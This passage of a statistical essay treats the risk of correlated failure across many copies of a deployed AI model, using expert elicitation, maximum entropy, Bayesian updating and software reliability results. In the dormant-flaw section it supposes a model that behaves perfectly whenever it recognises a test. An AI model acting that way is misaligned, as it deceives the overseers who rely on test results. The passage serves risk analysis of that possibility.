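| Medium | 15% | 0.14 |
| High | 50.5% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 |

Even "low" dependence raises the standard deviation of K from 3.1 to 22. The scale was designed for a few successive tasks in a control room, not for 1,000 copies.

### Asking about bad weeks

Instead of asking about pairs of copies, the analyst can also ask for quantiles of the share of copies that fail. A quantile is a level that the share stays below with a stated probability. She might ask, "How many copies fail in a typical first week? What number would you expect only one launch in 20 to exceed, and only one in 1,000?" An operations manager may find this easier than a question about two particular copies, because the company needs these numbers to decide how many staff to keep in reserve.

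These answers can also be used to check c. Suppose the manager says 3, 40 and 600. Then at least 600 copies fail in about 0.1% of launches, and in those launches any two given copies both fail at least 36% of the time. If m is 1%, c must be at least 0.1% × 36% / 1%, or 3.6%, so an answer of 2% for c would contradict the manager's answer of 600.

Another advantage of asking about K rather than the shared failure rate p is that people can observe K. Werner and colleagues describe studies for the nuclear industry in which experts refused to estimate a model's abstract parameters, so the analysts asked about measurable results and worked backwards to the parameters. More than one set of parameters can usually produce the same results, so this approach needs an additional rule, such as maximum entropy, to choose between them.

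The main weakness of the quantile method is that nobody has seen 1,000 launches. The manager can base the first answer, and perhaps the second, on experience, but the third depends on which disasters come to mind.

### Asking about named causes

The analyst can make those disasters explicit by asking the engineer to name the shared causes and say how badly each would affect the copies. Werner and colleagues describe a version of this method that Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro used for insurance losses. The expert lists the causes of an extreme loss in one line of business. For each cause, she then gives the probability that it was responsible, given that the loss occurred, and the probability that it would also produce an extreme loss in another line. Arbenz and Canestraro report that the actuaries they questioned found this easy.

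For two copies, the answers might look like this:

| Cause of copy 1's failure | Probability of the cause, given that copy 1 failed | Probability that copy 2 fails, given the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Corrupted shared database | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| Something in copy 1's own task | 80% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.9% |

The total is c, so these answers again give a ρ of 0.1. Unlike a correlation alone, they show where the dependence comes from. Two-thirds of it comes from faulty updates, which the company can address by updating a few copies at a time. The answers also help in assessing the risk of mass failure. An update that makes 90% of the copies fail would account for 8% of all failures if it happened in about 0.09% of weeks, while the corrupted database would never disable more than about a quarter of the copies.

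The engineer should avoid confusing the two middle columns, a mistake psychologists call the confusion of the inverse. A faulty update makes a copy fail 90% of the time, but only 8% of failures come from faulty updates. If she put 90% in both columns, c would be above 80%.

An experiment by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel, described by Werner and colleagues, gives some support for asking about causes one at a time. Participants explored a simulation in which three invented causes could give a rock anti-gravity, then estimated how likely the effect was under different conditions. They were least accurate when they estimated the probability for each combination of causes directly, and most accurate when they considered each cause without the others but allowed for causes that the model left out.

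That allowance for unlisted causes is crucial for copies of an AI model, because the engineer cannot name a dormant flaw that nobody has found. The analyst should add a row for causes that nobody has thought of. If the engineer moves two percentage points from the last row of causes to an unknown flaw that makes every copy fail, c rises from 10.9% to 12.9%, and the chance of mass failure rises by more than a fifth. She has no data for those two points, but leaving the row out would mean assuming that the list is complete.

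### Completing the distribution

Even good answers determine only part of the joint distribution. Decision analysts sometimes fill in the rest by maximum entropy, an approach that J. Eric Bickel and James Smith proposed for oil exploration in 2006. Experts state the probability that each well will find oil and, for each pair of wells, the probability that the second will find it if the first does. The analyst then chooses the highest-entropy joint distribution that matches these judgements.

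For the three copies that check payments, an m of 1% and a ρ of 0.1 determine everything except the probability that all three fail, which maximum entropy sets at 0.045%. For 1,000 copies, the analyst also has to ask whether the engineer accepts the method's prediction that in rare weeks nearly all the copies will fail.

Luis Montiel and Bickel later proposed drawing many distributions at random from all those that match the judgements. For the three copies, this makes every rate of joint failure between 0 and 0.109% equally likely. Suppose the company should add a human reviewer if all three copies fail together in more than 0.03% of weeks. The maximum-entropy answer of 0.045% is above that threshold, as are the rates in 72% of the sampled distributions. The other 28% are not, so the decision depends on how often the third copy fails when two already have, which nobody has asked the engineer.

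The 72% is not the probability that the reviewer is worth adding, because drawing distributions evenly is an assumption. With many copies, sampling this way can also make the range of possibilities look far too narrow. Suppose the analyst has no judgements and draws distributions of K at random, with every way of dividing the probability among the 1,001 totals equally likely. Nearly all draws put the chance of mass failure between 45% and 55%, although it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The analyst should therefore calculate the highest and lowest possible probabilities of mass failure instead of relying on a sample.

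### Why averaging experts creates dependence

A company will usually ask more than one engineer for an estimate. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) reports that averaging correlation estimates from additional experts usually improves accuracy much more than averaging estimates from one expert using additional methods. But averaging the experts' estimates of ρ is different from averaging their joint distributions.

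Suppose three engineers all believe that the copies fail independently, but one puts the failure probability at 0.1%, another at 1% and the third at 10%. The average of their joint distributions is a mixture prior in which p has a one-third chance of taking each value. Its mean is 3.7% and its variance is 0.0020, so

ρ = 0.0020 / (0.037 × 0.963) ≈ 0.056

None of the engineers believes that the copies' failures are correlated, but the averaged distribution has a correlation because the engineers disagree about something that all the copies share. In general, the covariance between two copies' failures in the averaged distribution is the average of the experts' covariances plus the variance of their values of m. If each of the three engineers had stated a ρ of 0.1, the averaged distribution would have a ρ of 0.15.

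Geometric averaging, by contrast, keeps the copies independent. The analyst multiplies the three probabilities that the engineers assign to each pattern of failures, takes the cube root, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Each engineer's probability for a pattern is a product with one factor for each copy, so the geometric average is also such a product.

| | Average m and ρ separately | Average the joint distributions | Geometric average |
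|---|---|---|---|
| Per-copy failure probability, m | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.03% |
| Failure correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| P(copy 2 fails), given that copy 1 failed | 3.7% | 9.1% | 1.03% |
| Standard deviation of K | 6.0 | 45 | 3.2 |
| P(K = 0), no copy fails | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.12 | 0.00003 |

The first column is the worst summary of what the engineers said. It gives almost no probability to a week without failures, although one engineer put that probability at 37%.

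Werner and colleagues note that neither kind of averaging preserves independence in general. Geometric averaging preserves it here because the engineers agree that all the events are independent, but it may not when another event is involved. Suppose two engineers agree that two copies fail independently with probability 1% each, and that an alarm stays silent unless both fail. One engineer is certain that the alarm will sound if both fail, while the other gives it a 1% chance. Geometrically averaging their full distributions lowers the probability that both copies fail from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000, although the engineers disagreed only about the alarm.

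Geometric averaging has the advantage of giving the same result whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. But it can be dangerous for forecasts of mass failure. Suppose one engineer believes the copies fail independently, another believes a single flaw makes either all of them fail or none, and both set m at 1%. The second engineer gives zero probability to every pattern in which some copies fail and others don't, so the geometric average does too. The only patterns left are that no copies fail or that all 1,000 do, and the first engineer considers the latter practically impossible. The combined forecast therefore makes it virtually certain that no copy will fail. An ordinary average of the two distributions keeps m at 1% and gives a 0.5% chance that every copy fails.

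Ordinary averaging is the better choice when engineers disagree about a flaw or failure rate that all the copies share. Werner and colleagues cite an argument that combined forecasts need to preserve independence only when there are structural grounds for it. The engineers might have such grounds if every failure came from a random fault in a separate machine. Even then, they would agree only that failures are independent once the fault rate is known, and their disagreement about that rate would still make failures correlated in the combined forecast.

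Before averaging, the analyst should find out why the engineers disagree. The engineer who said 10% contributes 90% of the combined m, and might have counted harmless test messages as confidential data. If so, the correlation of 0.056 comes from a misunderstanding of the question and is not evidence about the copies. Once the engineers all use the same definition, any remaining disagreement is a sign of real uncertainty about the model.

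The analyst can also give more weight to engineers who have judged dependence well before. Winkler and Clemen found that averaging only the most accurate experts reduced the error considerably. But Werner and colleagues cite a rainfall study in which the experts who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging dependence, so a good record of forecasting m is not enough to justify more weight. The company could ask its engineers how often two copies of an earlier model failed on the same task, compare their answers with the test records, and base the weights on their accuracy.

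## Updating after failures and after failure-free running

Once the copies are running, their results can replace some of the engineers' guesswork. How much one result should change the forecast for the next copy depends on the prior. Under the beta prior, if s of the n copies observed so far have failed, the next one fails with probability

(0.09 + s) / (9 + n)

To update the two-state prior, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observed results in that state, then rescales the two products so that they sum to one. If the first copy fails, the products are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the flaw and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for its absence. The probability of the flaw is now 0.009/0.00999, or about 90%, and the probability that the next copy fails is about 81%.

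The table gives the next copy's failure probability after different results.

| Results so far | Independent failures | Beta(0.09, 8.91) | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One copy, which failed | 1% | 10.9% | 81% |
| 100 copies, none failed | 1% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 100 copies, one failed | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 copies, ten failed | 1% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

The first column never changes because, under an independent prior, one copy's result gives no information about another's. In the other two columns, the effect of a failure depends on how many copies succeeded. Under the two-state prior, one failure alone makes the flaw very likely, but 99 successes alongside it almost rule it out. Incident reports usually leave out the copies that didn't fail, so an analyst who hears of a failure should first ask how many copies were running.

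The last row shows a weakness of the two-state prior. Ten failures in 100 suggest a rate of about 10%, but the prior allows only 90% and 0.1%. The 90 successes rule out the higher rate, so the forecast stays at 0.1%, even though the probability of ten failures at that rate is below 10⁻¹⁶. An analyst who gets this result should conclude that the list of states is incomplete. The beta prior gives some weight to every rate, so its forecast can move toward the observed rate.

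After 100 successes, mass failure is very unlikely under both priors. Under the two-state prior, the chance of mass failure starts at 1%, and just three successes reduce the flaw's probability to about one in 100,000. Under the beta prior, the chance of mass failure falls below 10⁻³⁰ after all 100. These forecasts assume that the copies will keep failing at the same rate as in the tests.

### A flaw that the tests cannot reveal

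That assumption fails if the model has a dormant flaw, which causes failures only under a condition absent from the tests. The condition might be a date, an unusual kind of request or a tool that the company hasn't connected yet. The analyst can represent this by adding a dormant flaw to the two-state prior as a third state, which she gives a probability of 1%. In this state, copies fail at the ordinary rate of 0.1% during the tests and at a rate of 90% once the condition appears.

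| State | Before the tests | Probability that 100 copies all pass | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active flaw | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | practically 0 |
| Dormant flaw | 1% | 0.905 | 1.01% |
| Neither flaw | 98% | 0.905 | 98.99% |

The dormant flaw becomes slightly more probable because the tests ruled out one of the alternatives. Its probability would still be 1.01% after a million successful tests. Evidence changes the odds between two states only if it is more likely under one than the other, and these test results are equally likely with a dormant flaw or no flaw.

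The tests were still worth running because they cut the chance of mass failure once the condition appears from 2% to about 1%, removing the half that came from the active flaw. But the forecast for a week in which the condition appears is almost exactly the original two-state prior, with a 1% chance that about 900 copies fail together.

More tests help only if some of them include the condition. Suppose the company draws a fresh input for every test, and one input in 10,000 contains the condition. After 100 successful tests, the odds of a dormant flaw have fallen by less than 1%. After 100,000, they have fallen by a factor of about 8,000. Four successful tests that deliberately include the condition would lower the odds slightly more than those 100,000 did, but nobody knows which condition to include.

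Successful tests can even raise the probability of a dormant flaw. Suppose the flaw makes copies behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, while copies without it fail 0.1% of the time. A model without the flaw has only a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 tests in a row, so if the copies pass them all, the probability of a dormant flaw rises from 1% to 60%. The increase depends on what other explanations the analyst allows. If she had also given a 10% prior probability to a model that never fails, the probability of a dormant flaw would rise to only about 9%.

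### Salako and Zhao on tests that may be correlated

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) found a similar reversal for safety software, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and then works out the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

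The software handles a series of randomly chosen test cases. Let x be the unknown probability that any given test fails, and let λ be the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. The results are independent if λ equals x, and positively correlated if λ is larger, so that failures and successes come in runs. In this model, which Klotz published in 1973, the probability of n successes in a row is

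(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ is 1, the probability of passing all n tests is 1 − x for any n. Software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however long the testing went on.

The assessor does not know x or λ. She states a probability θ that x is no higher than a target ε, which the developers were aiming for, and a probability φ that the results are positively correlated. (She also states a probability of negative correlation, which hardly affects the answer when no test fails.) Many joint priors for x and λ fit these statements. Salako and Zhao prove which of them gives the lowest confidence that x is below a required bound b. If all n tests succeed, and φ is at most 1 − θ, that lowest confidence is

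θA / [θA + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

Here A is the probability that software with a failure probability of ε passes all n tests. The three terms in the denominator stand for software that meets the target, software that just misses the bound with independent results, and software that just misses the bound with perfectly correlated results. If ε is above zero, the first two terms shrink as n grows but the third does not, so a long enough series of successes drives the lowest confidence towards zero.

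In their first example, θ is 75%, ε is one in 100,000 and b is one in 10,000. The table shows the formula's results for these values and an illustrative φ of 5%.

| Tests passed without failure | Lowest confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 85% |
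| 500,000 | above 99.9% | 9% |

Even a small doubt about independence can matter. In another example from Salako and Zhao, the software passes 100,000 tests. The bound that the assessor can claim with 99% confidence is 0.000047 if she is certain of independence, but 0.1, about 2,000 times higher, if she gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%.

The decline stops if the assessor allows for the possibility that the software has no faults, in which case ε is zero and A is one. In the reactor example, she gives this a probability of 70%. With a φ of 5%, her lowest confidence would rise towards 93% and stay there, because she cannot tell faultless software from perfectly correlated results, however many successes she sees.

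A few failures can help, because even one failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation, under which the tests would either all fail or all succeed. In an example about self-driving cars, confidence can then approach 100%, although each additional failure greatly increases the number of miles required. But if φ is at least as large as θ and the failures are isolated, the lowest confidence is zero no matter how many successes follow.

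The companion paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, assumes that the assessor can state a complete prior for x but not how x and λ are related. They try three beta priors with a mean of one in 10,000 and a 5% doubt in each direction. The lowest confidence is at first close to the result under independence, but later it peaks and falls towards zero. They suggest mundane explanations for misleading successes, such as test cases easier than real use or a checking program that misses failures.

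The falling confidence in the bound on x is a practical warning only if whatever made the results agree, such as easy test cases, might change after launch. This is because, if λ is 1, software that has succeeded once never fails again, so the model itself predicts no future failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that the most pessimistic prior depends on the claim. Assuming independence given the failure rate, they find that the lowest probability of the software handling its next m demands without failure always rises with more successes.

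The model also describes successive runs of one system, whereas copies run side by side. Its correlation fades with distance, so if neighbouring tests have a correlation of 0.1, tests two steps apart have a correlation of 0.01. Every pair of exchangeable copies has the same correlation. The numbers therefore don't transfer to 1,000 copies, but the reason for the decline still applies, because passed tests can never lower the probability of a state in which every test would be passed.

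### What one model's copies reveal about other models

Results from many copies of a model are strong evidence about that model but weak evidence about any other. If 10 of 1,000 copies fail, the model's failure rate under these inputs is about 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The sample size for estimating this rate is 1,000 because the copies' results are independent given the rate.

Suppose the company instead wants to know the average failure rate of all the models it might build in the same way. The 1,000 copies then provide a single draw, since they all have the rate of one model. The earlier formula for the effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], answers this question. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 copies of one model estimate the average as precisely as about ten copies that each come from a different model. If the company tests 100 copies of each of ten models, the effective sample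 size is 92, and one copy of each of 1,000 models gives the full 1,000. (A single model can be worth ten results instead of one because measuring its rate precisely reveals more than learning whether one copy failed.)

Using the formula for the wrong question can lead to large errors. After 1,000 successes, the beta prior gives this model's next copy a failure probability of 0.009%. An analyst who counted the successes as ten would put it at 0.47%, about 50 times too high. The opposite mistake is to treat the 1,000 successes as a long safety record for the company's next model. If the analyst treats the beta prior's two parameters as known, her forecast for a new model stays at 1% however well the old one did. She can learn about new models from old ones only if she is uncertain about those parameters, and then she needs results from several models.

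The same issue applies to inputs. If a thousand copies all answer the same question, their answers show whether the model can handle it, but that question is only one draw from those the model will face.

### Shared flaw or spread: Pólya's urn

Even complete records of which copies failed may not show why they failed together. The Pólya urn is an example. An urn starts with 9 red balls and 891 white ones. For each copy, someone draws a ball at random, and the copy fails if the ball is red. They then put the ball back and add 100 more of the same colour before the next draw.

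The first copy fails with probability 9/900, or 1%. If it fails, the urn then holds 109 red balls out of 1,000, so the second copy fails with probability 10.9%. If the first 100 copies all succeed, the next one fails with probability 9/10,900, or 0.08%. The urn and the beta prior give the same forecasts after every possible sequence of results.

Under the beta prior, however, a failure is only evidence of a high shared rate and doesn't affect the other copies. In the urn, each result changes the chances for later copies, as when a copy saves a bad shortcut or a good solution in notes that the others read. The joint distributions are identical, so neither the number nor the order of failures distinguishes the two.

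An experiment can distinguish a shared flaw from failures that spread between copies if it includes an isolated comparison group, which was missing in the Hugging Face case. Suppose the company randomly assigns 500 copies to work in isolation, lets the other 500 communicate, and gives both groups the same kinds of task. If the copies share an unknown failure rate, about the same fraction fails in each group. If failures spread as in the urn, each isolated copy has its own urn, so about 5 ± 2 of them fail. The connected group would have no failures in 69% of weeks and many in a few others. A week with 100 failures in each group would therefore point to a shared flaw, while 100 among the connected copies and 5 among the isolated ones would point to spread.

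The company can also cause a failure on purpose, for example by having one test copy post a corrupted file. If failures spread, copies that read the file become more likely to fail. If the copies only share a failure rate, the deliberate failure has no effect on the others and gives no evidence about them. Records of which copies contacted each other are weaker evidence, because copies that communicate may also have similar tasks.

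Both causes can operate in the same deployment. If 50 isolated copies and 200 connected ones fail, then 50 failures occur without communication, and communication adds another 150.

### After an update or a new prompt

All of this evidence concerns one version of the model, and an update can make it partly obsolete. Suppose the analyst thinks an update will leave the failure rate unchanged with a probability of 80%, and that otherwise the new version's rate is a fresh draw from the beta prior. After 100 successes by the old version, the new version's first copy fails with probability

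0.8 × 0.08% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.27%

A longer record for the old version cannot bring this probability below 0.2%, because it gives no information about a newly drawn rate. But if 50 copies of the new version all succeed in testing, the next copy's failure probability falls to about 0.07%.

A simpler approach is to count each old result as, say, half a result. The 100 successes then count as 50, which gives 0.15%. This figure goes to zero as the old record grows, so the approach suits small changes in the failure rate but not the risk that an update introduces a new flaw.

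Salako and Zhao describe earlier conservative methods for a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. These methods use the record from the old system or environment when there is evidence that failure is no more likely than before. For an AI model, a developer's intention to improve the model is not enough evidence.

If only the instructions change, evidence about the weights still applies, but evidence about the old instructions does not. In the earlier hierarchical prior, each group's failure rate depended on the model's typical rate and on how good the group's instructions were. If all 500 copies that answer e-mails run for a week without failing, their failure probability falls from 1% to 0.29%. For a group with new instructions, it falls only to 0.50%, and more successes by the first group would not lower it further. The successes show that the model's typical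 rate is low, but the new instructions may still be poor. New instructions could also trigger a dormant flaw.

### Conditioning or maximising entropy again

So far the analyst has updated by conditioning, which means dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Some information excludes no possibilities, such as an engineer's report that a certain flaw, if present, would make each copy fail with 90% probability. Grove and Halpern (2013) explain in *Probability Update* that an analyst cannot condition on a statement about a probability unless it corresponds to an event among the possibilities being considered.

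The usual alternative is to treat the statement as a new constraint and choose the distribution that satisfies it while staying as close as possible to the old one. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, the sum over all patterns of

P′(x) · log[P′(x)/P(x)]

where P is the old distribution and P′ the new one. If the old distribution gives every pattern equal weight, this amounts to maximising entropy under the new constraint. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) describes the method as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule, which handles evidence that changes an event's probability without making it certain. Jeffrey's rule in turn generalises conditioning, so the methods agree when the analyst simply learns that a copy failed.

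Constraints can also change her forecast in ways that conditioning cannot. If she starts with Carnap's equal weight on every pattern, conditioning leaves her forecast for the remaining copies at 1/2, but a constraint can move it to 1%. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) makes this point about ignorant belief states in general.

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximising entropy conflicts with ordinary probability in another way. Their example concerned the energy of a physical system, but the argument also applies to copies. Maximising entropy with no constraints, the analyst gives each copy a 1/2 probability of failing and any two copies a 1/4 probability of both failing. She knows that if she learned the expected share of failures, r, she would change these probabilities to r and r². Her present probabilities should equal the averages of those she might adopt later,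 so E[r] = 1/2 and E[r²] = 1/4. Then Var(r) = E[r²] − E[r]² = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so she would have to be certain, before learning anything, that r is exactly 1/2.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency and that the results agree with Bayes' rule. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, rejected this reply and a second one, and Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the interpretation of inductive probabilities*, rejected another defence of Jaynes. A defender can say that r cannot have a probability because it describes a constraint on beliefs, not an event. That answer is hard to maintain if r comes from counting failures in a large deployment, because the analyst could have been uncertain about the count beforehand, and a mixture prior represents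 that uncertainty.

### Judy Benjamin and the severity of a flaw

Bas van Fraassen raised a different problem in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in an area divided into four equal quarters. Two are in Blue territory, which is her own side's, and two are in Red territory. In each territory, one quarter belongs to the Headquarters Company and the other to the Second Company. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company's quarter.

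Most people think the message should leave Judy's probability of being in Blue territory at 1/2, since the message describes only what follows if she is in Red. Minimising relative entropy raises this probability to 53.3%. According to Grove and Halpern, the method raises it for any odds other than 1 to 1, so Judy could expect the increase before hearing the message. Douven and Romeijn (2009) add that the other rules of this kind also change the probability, each by a different amount, and that nobody has a principled reason to choose one of them.

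The effect can be enormous when there are many copies of a model. Suppose the analyst gives a flaw a probability of 1% but knows nothing about its severity, so maximum entropy gives each copy a 1/2 probability of failing if the flaw is present. The engineer then tells her that the correct figure is 90%. For a single copy, minimising relative entropy lowers the flaw's probability from 1% to 0.69%. Each further copy multiplies the flaw's odds by another 0.69, so with 1,000 copies the probability falls below 10⁻¹⁶⁰, even though she has learned only that the flaw is more severe than she assumed.

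Changing what happens under the flaw adds relative entropy for every copy, so the method makes the flaw improbable instead. The analyst can prevent this by keeping the 1% as a constraint alongside the new one, but the method doesn't require her to.

The intuitive answer to Judy's problem, that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, also has a difficulty. If the message had ruled out the Second Company's quarter of Red territory, ordinary conditioning would have raised the probability of Blue to 2/3. Van Fraassen, who credits this observation to Peter Williams, took it to refute the view that Blue always stays at 1/2.

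Grove and Halpern defend the intuition by treating the message as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy starts with a uniform prior over headquarters' possible beliefs, conditions on the message, and averages the beliefs that remain. Her probability of being in Blue territory then stays at 1/2 whatever the odds in the message. The result depends on their assumptions, including their choice of which quantities the prior is uniform over and their assumption that headquarters would always have sent a message of this form.

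Other philosophers have drawn different conclusions. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem, and *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) makes sense of the maximum-entropy answer. Williamson (2011) disputes that departures from conditioning count against his approach. *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) argues that the rational response is in general a family of distributions, not a single one.

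The most useful question for the analyst is Grove and Halpern's, about what else headquarters might have said. If the engineer describes the severity of every flaw on a standard list, her report is no evidence that this flaw is present, and its probability should stay at 1%. But suppose she would mention the flaw 50% of the time if it were present, because she would have seen signs of it, and 5% of the time if it were absent. Conditioning on her mention of it then raises the flaw's probability to about 9%.
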